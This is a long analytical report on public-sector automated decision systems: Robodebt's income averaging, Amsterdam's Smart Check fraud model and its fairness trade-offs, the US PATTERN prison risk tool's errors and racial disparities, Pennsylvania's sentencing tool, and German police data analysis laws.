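Robodebt used simple automation rather than machine learning, and anyone with a calculator could reproduce its results. Averaging works well enough for a person whose pay hardly changes, but people who need benefits for part of a year are unlikely to have steady pay. In 2014, about 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, according to official statistics quoted in The Conversation by an expert who analysed averaging for the royal commission.

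The department could therefore easily have tested averaging without new software. It could have taken old reviews in which staff had obtained payslips, applied averaging to the same people, and counted the false debts.

Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing it with "policy, legal or external stakeholders", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Her director, Jason Ryman, agreed but felt pressed for time. The department did run a pilot from early 2015, according to its successor, Services Australia. But if a pilot's success is measured by the debts it raises, false debts count as successes unless someone checks them against payslips.

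### The advice that Robodebt needed new legislation

The department's first outline of the scheme, in June 2014, did not mention the law as an obstacle. The department then told the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for social security policy, about the proposal. In November, David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, wrote in an email that his branch would not support it because averaging "does not accord with legislation" that required a fortnightly assessment. Lawyers at Social Services reached the same view. According to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, the royal commissioner found no evidence that anyone passed the lawyers' advice to the department developing the scheme at the time.

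In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed a briefing that warned the scheme would need legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet weeks later said no legislation was needed. The royal commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he never asked what had changed. He rejected the finding and said he had understood averaging to be an established practice.

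The department had power to automate. BTW Media notes that the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows computers to make decisions under the departmental secretary's control. But a general power to use computers could not create a debt that did not exist under the entitlement rules.

A bill would probably have stopped Robodebt or changed it, because ministers would have had to ask parliament to replace actual fortnightly income with an average, and the example above is easy to explain in debate. But parliament might still have agreed, which would have made averaging lawful, and the woman who lost her job halfway through the year would have legally owed A$5,850. The government therefore needed to test the method as well as check its legality.

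### Four years of defending the scheme

Criticism grew after the department moved the process online in 2016 and began sending about 20,000 letters a week. The government replied that recipients could correct the figures and that the scheme was lawful. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, repeatedly found that debts based on averaging were invalid. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of his rulings.

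*'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that in September 2017 lawyers at the Department of Social Services sought advice that would justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, a former judge, later told a witness that the department's legal argument was "really unconvincing". The witness conceded that, with hindsight, the department should have consulted outside lawyers, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023).

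In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose debt was based on averaging, and the court declared the debt unlawful. The government then stopped relying on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it reduced to zero all debts based even partly on averaging. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) records.

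By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them. Some people went hungry, and some died by suicide.

### The Royal Commission, the settlements and the reforms

A new government set up the royal commission in August 2022. Holmes heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that it produced inaccurate results and did not follow the Social Security Act. She criticised the departments' lawyers and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office had investigated the scheme but failed to stop it. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct.

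Several recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would have changed events in 2015. Every new policy proposal would have to state whether it needs a change in the law, and include any legal advice on that point when it goes to cabinet. Agencies would have to document the assumptions behind the savings they expect. The commission also asked the government to consider creating a common legal framework for automated decisions, with published business rules and algorithms, and a body with power to audit the systems for fairness and bias. Because the commission asked the government only to consider these last two measures, the government could accept the recommendations without promising to create either.

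In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. It did not accept a further proposal to end the special secrecy of cabinet documents. That secrecy had helped keep the early legal warnings from the public. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and the law that created it also revived a council to oversee administrative review. In November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on the framework for automated decisions.

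Victims had settled their class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with only A$112 million in compensation. They agreed to this before the royal commission revealed how much officials had known, and their lawyers later reopened the case. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of this, averaging A$3,800 each. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

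In September 2026 parliament passed a law exempting these payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the exemption, Centrelink might have treated the compensation as income and reduced people's benefits again. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government expected to pay the compensation before the end of the year.

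## Amsterdam's fraud model, tested first and then abandoned

The Dutch tax authority and Australia's welfare department put their systems into full use, and journalists, tribunals and courts later exposed the errors. Amsterdam tried to find errors in its system before full use. In 2019 its welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select social assistance applications for investigation. The department assessed the model's risks, tested it for bias, corrected it and tried it on real applicants. The city abandoned the model in November 2023.

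Much of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Their main article, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), follows the officials and their critics, while Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the statistics. Such independent evaluations of public-sector AI in use are comparatively rare, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency.

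### What the model did

A caseworker reviews every application for social assistance in Amsterdam and passes suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city.

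Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the proportion that found something. After the childcare benefit scandal, the city also wanted to show that it could do this fairly. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

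The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for how risk changes with each input and adds up the results, so staff can see what each input contributed to a score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They knew this might not be enough. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that such stand-ins can be hard to spot.

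The training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations, were a bigger problem. The city admitted that its staff had labelled cases partly by subjective judgment. The label was "investigation-worthy" rather than "fraudulent", so an honest mistake could qualify. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

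### Approval from the experts, objections from the council

The city completed a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

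The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021 and advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. The council also objected to using year of birth and to the lack of democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The developers dropped age and some other inputs but carried on with the model.

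### Why the measures of fairness conflict

To test for bias, the city had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much depends on that choice:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the group's flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
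| False positive share | Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harsher on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate but harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures, though all four rows describe the same flags.

The table implies that the groups had different base rates, with about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants counting as investigation-worthy. Suppose a model flagged 60% of the investigation-worthy applications and 30% of the others in both groups, which sounds like equal treatment. About 36% of the flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 25% for non-Dutch applicants. This difference comes entirely from the base rates and would disappear only if the model never flagged anyone wrongly.

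Tuning cannot equalise all four measures while the base rates differ and the model still wrongly flags some applications. But a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The base rates are also doubtful, since they rest on staff judgments. If staff judged foreigners' applications more harshly, part of the gap between 47% and 60% reflects their bias.

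The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. By that measure, a model that wrongly flagged 14% of each group would count as fair. But with the base rates above, it would flag about 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones, a difference that an honest foreign applicant might reasonably call discrimination.

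A good score on any of these measures doesn't make a system lawful either. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* that Dutch law allows a seemingly neutral practice to disadvantage a protected group only if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. A court has to weigh this in context, which no metric can do.

### Testing and reweighting

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

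The developers ran the same test on the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found roughly the opposite pattern. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants warranted investigation. A simple version of the method would count each Western case that warranted investigation as 1.25 cases and each such non-Western case as 0.83. These weights would be reversed for cases that needed no investigation. In the reweighted data, half of each group would warrant investigation, so the model would be less likely to learn to use another input as a stand-in for nationality.

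In the tests, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal testing. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

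Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that correcting the model for bias on one trait could leave it biased against people with certain combinations of traits. It might treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications and ran from April to August 2023, according to the city's research platform, or from June to August, according to Lighthouse. A flag now had real consequences, though it did not determine the outcome. One enforcement employee checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and someone in another department decided the application.

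The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing those who warranted it. Lighthouse thinks the cut-off for flagging was too low, which is plausible because more than half the cases in the model's training data warranted investigation. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

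The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It says the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether people screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed them alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. On performance, Lighthouse's account deserves more weight because Lighthouse published the underlying counts.

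"Inconclusive" may still be a fair description of the bias result. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrong flags for women and 80 for men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A pilot of this size could hardly have settled De Zwart's worry about combinations of traits, because dividing the applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands gives 24 groups with an average of 67 people and about seven wrong flags in each.

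### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed in April 2024 not to extend it.

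The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is less than a quarter of what it had hoped to save each year. The cost estimate is rough because existing staff did much of the work.

### Three readings of the result

The city found that the model performed poorly after 1,600 applications, long before it could do harm on the scale of Robodebt, so the city can claim that its process worked. But the formal assessments contributed little to this, because the city completed them and still went ahead. It abandoned the model because of the wrong flags it counted in live use. The Algorithm Register lists the model as "out of use" but still includes fairer treatment and better selection among its advantages.

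De Zwart and other critics conclude that no city should score welfare applicants this way. Amnesty International (2023) had already argued that it is virtually impossible to build such systems without bias or discrimination. The pilot is weak evidence for such a general claim because it tested only one model, with a small training set and probably a badly chosen cut-off. The conflict between fairness measures does not prove the claim either, because it applies just as much to caseworkers. The critics' better argument is that if about 3% of applications are fraudulent, the city has to justify profiling everyone else, however accurate its model is. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but do not apply.

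Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, had a different concern, that by stopping, the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured but not corrected. The alderman required near-certainty that the model did not discriminate, but nobody required the same of the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always argued this, but she did not see it as a reason to use the model.

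In a 2024 letter to the city council, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias among caseworkers, because every human has it. He announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. This is sensible because random checks show how often people who were not under suspicion have made errors, which Smart Check's training data could not show. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

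### Why the city was able to stop

Several circumstances made it easier for Groot Wassink to stop. Caseworkers could take the work back, and the city had built the model itself, so it had no large supplier contract to break. The city had also said beforehand that the pilot would test both bias and performance, which made a bad result hard to excuse. After the childcare scandal, continuing looked politically riskier than stopping, and journalists already had the model's code and documentation. He was not rejecting algorithms in general; the City of Amsterdam (2023) had written in October 2023 that giving them up entirely was neither possible nor desirable.

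National law sets the conditions for social assistance, but no law required Amsterdam to check them with a model, so an alderman could end the project with an announcement. Officials had been able to start it without a vote for the same reason. City council members heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, when the pilot was originally due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it. The Participation Council had objected a year earlier, but it could only advise. The city has since abolished that council, following a proposal made in December 2023.

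If a national law had ordered cities to score every applicant, Groot Wassink might have needed parliament's permission to switch the model off, even with the same pilot results.

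## The US First Step Act and the prison risk tool it ordered built in 210 days

Unlike Amsterdam, the US Justice Department was not free to abandon its tool, because the First Step Act ordered it to release one that predicts how likely each federal prisoner is to reoffend. The Act also made a prisoner's chance of leaving early depend partly on the result. When reviewers later found mistakes in the tool, the department corrected it while prisons kept using it.

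Donald Trump signed the act on 21 December 2018, after it passed both houses of Congress with bipartisan support. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019), which introduced the finished tool, puts the 210-day deadline at 20 July 2019. The act required four risk levels (minimum, low, medium and high), regular reassessment based partly on things prisoners can change, and consultation with an Independent Review Committee of outside experts. It let the department use existing tools where appropriate. The act did not require validation before the tool's release. After release, the attorney general had to validate it every year and publish the result, and also check for unwarranted differences in reoffending between demographic groups with the same classification.

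### What a score decides

Federal prisoners can earn time credits by taking part in approved activities such as drug treatment, literacy classes or vocational training. The credits let them move earlier to supervised release, home confinement or a halfway house. Prisoners whose offence does not disqualify them earn 10 days for every 30 days of successful participation. Those at minimum or low risk earn another 5 days if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments.

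Someone who takes part for 720 days, about two years, would earn 240 days of credit at medium risk and up to 360 at low risk, a difference of four months. The risk level also affects whether prisoners can use their credits. For most people, the cutoff between low and medium risk therefore matters far more than the other two cutoffs.

### Three months to build a model

The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, hired Grant Duwe, Zachary Hamilton and Alex Kigerl to develop the tool in April 2019. A partial government shutdown that winter had already cut into the 210 days, according to the institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Attorney General William Barr released the tool, named PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), on 19 July and called it "a good initial step".

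The developers used the records of 222,970 people who had left federal prison between the 2009 and 2015 fiscal years. They built the model on the 149,269 who left by 2013 and kept the other 73,701 for validation. General recidivism meant a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years, excluding most traffic offences. Violent recidivism meant a new arrest for a suspected act of violence. The developers used boosted regression to choose the items that best predicted these outcomes. It builds a prediction in many small steps, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

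They then turned the results into whole numbers that prison staff could add up. On the general scale for men, for example, the coefficient for age was 0.07, so each step down through six age bands added 7 points, from 0 for the oldest men to 35 for the youngest. The tool has four scales, which cover general and violent recidivism for men and for women. A prisoner's overall risk level is the higher of the general and violent ratings.

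For example, a 35-year-old man might have a moderate criminal record, no history of violence, no misconduct in prison and an untreated drug problem. Under the 2020 version, he would get 21 points for his age and 16 for his record. He would lose 4 points for a high school diploma and another 4 for completing two programs. His total of 29 would put him at low risk, which ran from 9 to 30 points. Without the two programs, he would have 33 points and be at medium risk.

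The developers judged the scales by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen released prisoner who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. On the validation data, the four scales scored between 0.77 and 0.80, better than most such tools in US prisons.

After public comment, the department revised the tool. The revision removed two items believed to worsen racial disparities, according to a later summary by the National Institute of Justice. The prisons began scoring everyone in custody with this version, PATTERN 1.2, in January 2020. Five months later, in *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Stimson (2020) called the tool neutral and said it incorporated the best of current risk tools,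 though he also described the program as a work in progress. Most of the tool's mistakes were in the developers' data and code, where readers of the published reports were unlikely to notice them.

### What the first review found

In August 2020 the institute hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the annual review. They examined the developers' data and code, and by January 2021 they had found so many errors that the institute postponed the validation until the tool had been corrected.

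The simplest errors were misprints that ended up in the prisons' scoring. On the violence scale for women, the points for criminal history should have run from 0 to 10 but ran from 0 to 20. The extra 10 points could raise a woman from low to medium risk. Two other items had the wrong points, and the published cutoff between minimum and low risk for men was off by two points.

A deeper problem was that the developers had measured age and 11 other items, including misconduct and program participation, as they stood when a prisoner was released. Prison staff score people at each assessment, which can be years earlier. A man who arrives at 25 and leaves at 31 gets 35 points for his age on arrival, but the developers' data counted him as 31, which is worth 21 points. The 14-point difference is enough to move someone from the top of the low-risk band into the high-risk one. Because the weights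 came from people at the end of their sentences, the validation had not shown how well those weights worked on new arrivals.

Other items did not measure what their names suggested. "Programs completed" included programs a prisoner had taken part in but not completed. Each day of work in the federal prison industries counted as a separate work program. Prisoners who had finished both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential kind, which counted for less. The developers had meant to exclude people known to have died, since they could not reoffend, but the data included more than 1,600 of them.

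Hester and Labrecque reran the regression with the corrected variables. The weights changed for 37 of the 60 item possibilities (15 items on each of four scales). They then compared the two versions on everyone in custody on 28 November 2020:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prisoners compared | 122,891 | 7,778 |
| In a different risk category after correction | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Low before, medium or high after | 2,337 | 248 |
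| Medium before, low after | 2,793 | 100 |
| Total crossing the low-medium line | 5,130 | 348 |

Roughly as many men moved to a higher risk category as to a lower one because the reviewers set the new category boundaries to reproduce the old distribution as closely as possible. This balance therefore doesn't show that the errors were harmless. The new categories also come from another model with errors of its own, so they aren't necessarily the correct ones.

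The mistakes could have denied the extra five days a month to the 2,893 people who moved from medium to low. The National Institute of Justice said the mistakes had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the Covid pandemic had kept prisoners from completing programs. However, the Bureau of Prisons had also used the score, among other factors, to decide who could serve their sentence at home during the pandemic. The review contains no estimate of how many people the errors kept in prison.

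The original version of the review, published on 20 January 2021, committed the bureau to reassessing all 14,170 people whose category changed in the comparison. A revised version reduced this to the 1,745 people whose category changed because of the misprints alone. The attorney general had not yet approved new weights, so the bureau could not apply them.

### The corrected version and the racial disparities

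The department fixed the misprints first and kept the old weights while it consulted the Independent Review Committee and others. The rebuilt tool, PATTERN 1.3, appeared in December 2021, and the department adopted it in April 2022. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, dates the tool's first use to May. By then, the prisons had spent almost 16 months using weights that the department knew were unreliable.

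Version 1.3 had the right variables but, in the words of the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), "neither exacerbated nor solved" the tool's racial bias. The reviewers compared people of different groups who had the same score. If the score meant the same thing for everyone, their reoffending rates would match. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which covers people who left prison in the 2019 fiscal year, gives these differences for general recidivism, in percentage points:

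| Compared with white prisoners with the same score | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9 |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 |

A minus sign means the tool overpredicted the group's risk relative to white prisoners. The figure for Asian women is based on only 96 people and could be due to chance. For Black men and women, the overprediction had grown since the previous year. The violence scale for men instead underpredicted Black men's risk relative to white men's. Black men were about 5 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence.

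The false positive rates differ even more. Among men with no new arrest or return to custody within three years, the general scale had rated 41% of Black men and 19% of white men as medium or high risk. Part of that gap comes from different base rates, as with Amsterdam's fraud model, because 50% of the Black men and 43% of the white men in the data reoffended. But base rates cannot explain the differences between people with the same score, so those differences are better evidence of bias.

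In April 2022 the attorney general also raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on the general scales. This made more people eligible for the extra credits and increased the proportion of minority prisoners among them. The change narrowed the gap between groups in who benefits, but it did not change what a given score means for each group.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted the tool to predict new convictions rather than new arrests. In the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022), it argued that arrests reflect where and whom the police choose to stop, and that many never lead to a conviction. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour, the real overprediction is larger than the table shows. The department had replied to similar criticism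 in 2020 that it lacked the data and that other federal agencies used a similar definition of recidivism. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect reconviction data, but a year later the institute could not say when the data would be ready.

### How much the accuracy figures prove

PATTERN does predict reoffending. Its AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 in the 2024 review and from 0.75 to 0.79 in the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). About 10% of the men rated minimum risk on the general scale reoffended within three years, compared with 31% at low risk, 59% at medium and 78% at high. Prisoners can also change their level. About 30% of men had a lower level on the general scale at their last assessment than at their first, and they reoffended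 less than men whose level stayed the same. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn reached similar conclusions in a journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (2025), though two of them were the reviewers the institute had hired. The Dutch State gave the court no comparable evidence for SyRI.

Still, the AUC was at least as high before the correction as after it. The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people across the whole population, so it can stay steady while thousands of people cross a boundary between risk levels. The developers calculated the figures published in January 2020 with the intended points, but the prisons scored people with the misprinted ones, so the figures did not describe the tool the prisons used.

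A tool with a good AUC can also produce many false positives when the outcome is rare. Among people the violence scale put at medium or high risk, only 32% of the men and 18% of the women had a new arrest for violence within three years. That scale alone would have put 1,597 of the 35,136 men in the 2024 review above the cutoff and denied them the chance of extra credits.

Everyone in these reviews had left prison before staff began using PATTERN, so the reviewers worked out from old records what each person would have scored. The data therefore cannot show whether staff fill in the forms correctly or whether the promise of credits changes how prisoners behave.

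The act's own annual review found the errors and published them, whereas Robodebt ran for four years without a comparable check. But the reviewers mostly needed the developers' data, code and documents, and nearly all of these existed before the prisons began scoring people. Another team could have rerun the code in the six months between the tool's release and its first use. The Independent Review Committee questioned the developers at length during the revision and asked for many extra analyses, apparently without finding the errors. Congress could have required an independent rerun before the tool's first use, even if that meant missing a deadline.

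### Oversight since 2024

The next review was supposed to cover people who left prison from October 2019 onward, the first group to include prisoners with real PATTERN scores. In January 2026, the newest PATTERN review on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' public list of reports under the act, *AG Reports on FSA*, was still the one from August 2024. The attorney general's duty to report to Congress on the act expired in 2025, and GAO recommended that Congress consider extending it. Another section of the act requires yearly validation of the tool and sets no end date.

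GAO also found that, of 57,902 people who entered federal prisons between June 2022 and March 2024, only about 75% had their first risk assessment within the required 28 days. It found mistakes in the records of who had taken part in programs, too. Completing programs lowers a prisoner's score, so these mistakes could produce wrong scores even if the tool weights every factor correctly. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee time credits and compliance with the act. The office's published list of duties does not include validating PATTERN.

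Justice Department offices disagree about how serious the tool's effects are. PATTERN appears twice in the 2025 inventory of federal AI uses, and both entries describe its output as recidivism risk scores. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* that the Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact AI and the Bureau of Prisons did not. The high-impact category covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Only high-impact uses have to report their potential impacts and safeguards, so the Bureau, which applies the scores to prisoners, did not have to report them. Its classification is hard to reconcile with the act, under which the risk level helps set how fast a prisoner earns credit.

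### Pennsylvania's ten-year route

Pennsylvania took much longer to carry out a similar order. In 2010 its legislature told the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk tool to help judges find people who might suit an alternative sentence, and courts began using it in July 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) traces what happened in between.

The tool adds up points for age, gender, prior convictions and a few other facts to give a score from 0 to 18. From 2017 to 2019, the commission received more than 100 public statements about it, nearly all hostile. Critics called it racist, and probation officers warned that it would add to their workload. The commission's staff told Pruss that the law required them to continue. They did change the tool repeatedly, including by making it predict reconviction instead of rearrest, a change that critics of PATTERN are still seeking.

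Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the tool's accuracy and fairness in 2019, before it was adopted. They advised the commission to drop the high-risk category or at least raise its threshold, to stop using gender as a factor, and to drop the separate scale for violent crime because it produced too many false positives. The commission raised the threshold and dropped the violence scale, but kept gender and the high-risk category. The audit kept a weak scale out of the courts, but federal prisons still use PATTERN's violence scale.

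Judges mostly ignored what remained of the tool, which by then showed them only a small box that read "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a background report on the defendant. The judges Pruss interviewed called the tool "useless" and "a waste of time", and the commission's own early analysis found no effect on sentences. She spoke to only 15 judges, 17% of those she approached, but they were probably more familiar with such tools than most of their colleagues.

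Pruss attributes judges' neglect of the tool partly to the commission having stripped it down in response to criticism, and partly to local habits about background reports and poor communication with judges. The auditors had not consulted judges, and their projections assumed that every judge would follow the tool's suggestions. A few interviews with judges might have revealed the problem before the courts adopted the tool. Federal prison staff are not similarly free to ignore PATTERN, because the First Step Act ties days of credit to the risk level.

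## German police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

Police in the German state of Hesse bought data analysis software in 2017, before the state parliament passed a law authorizing it in 2018, whereas the US Congress ordered a risk tool that did not yet exist. Hamburg then adopted nearly the same law as Hesse but never used it. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the part of both laws that let police analyse data to prevent future crimes. The judges worked out most of the risks from the wording of the laws, without testing any software, and legislators could have done the same before voting.

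### What the laws allowed

German states run their own police forces, which keep records in many separate databases. Section 25a of Hesse's police act and section 49 of Hamburg's act on police data allowed officers to join these databases and analyse them automatically in "justified individual cases". Officers could do this to avert a danger to certain protected interests, or to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had arisen. The court reviewed only the second power.

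The software could look for connections between people, groups, organisations and objects, filter out what seemed unimportant, match new information with known facts and analyse data statistically. Neither law limited the methods of analysis or named the databases that police could include.

According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Automated data analysis* (2023), Hesse's police had not used the most far-reaching powers their law gave them. But the wording of both Hesse's and Hamburg's laws would have allowed a form of predictive policing in which software rates how dangerous a particular person is.

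### The purchase before the law

Hesse bought the program Gotham from the US company Palantir and ran it as hessenDATA. A parliamentary committee of inquiry reconstructed the purchase in the Hessischer Landtag's *Zwischenbericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/3* (2019). Police headquarters made a preliminary check in November 2016, and in April 2017 responsibility moved from the state's criminal police office to the Frankfurt police. The state first bought the software for a limited period under an urgent procedure, citing the threat of Islamist terrorism. It analyzed the market only for the later long-term contract. The committee's list of steps before the first contract includes professional and legal reviews, but no test of how often the software would connect the wrong people.

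Hesse's parliament set up the inquiry on 20 June 2018, five days before the date of section 25a, which authorized the software. Legislators were asking whether the police had had a legal basis for using it, and whether, when and how they had involved the state's data protection commissioner. The committee's majority found no breach of procurement law. Members from three opposition parties wrote dissenting reports.

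EU member states had until May 2018, after the purchase, to put the police duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) into national law. According to the judgment, Hesse's legislators created section 25a mainly to take proper account of people's right to control their personal data. The explanatory memorandum also argued that, without such software, police could miss signs of imminent crimes because their databases were separate, and it cited the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU. That is a reasonable argument for joining databases, but it is not evidence of what happens to people whom the software wrongly connects to a crime. Hesse's police had been using the system since the year before section 25a was created, so they could have reviewed a sample of past searches for the legislators.

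Hamburg's law took effect on 24 December 2019. Its drafters changed Hesse's term "data analysis" to "data interpretation", mainly to make clear that they did not mean self-learning algorithms. Hamburg's police had never used the power by the time of the judgment.

### Whose data the police searched

At the court hearing in December 2022, Hesse's interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA and that police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of these fell under the crime prevention power, which the court later found unconstitutional, and 2,000 under the power to avert dangers.

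The platform automatically took in data from three police databases. One was the case management system, which holds complaints, investigation reports and notes on traffic accidents, along with the names of witnesses and people who report crimes. Officers could also analyse data from seized phones and lists of the phones that had connected to a particular mast. A single request for such a list produces about 100,000 records. The ministry said it used phone traffic data only to avert dangers, but section 25a did not clearly impose that limit.

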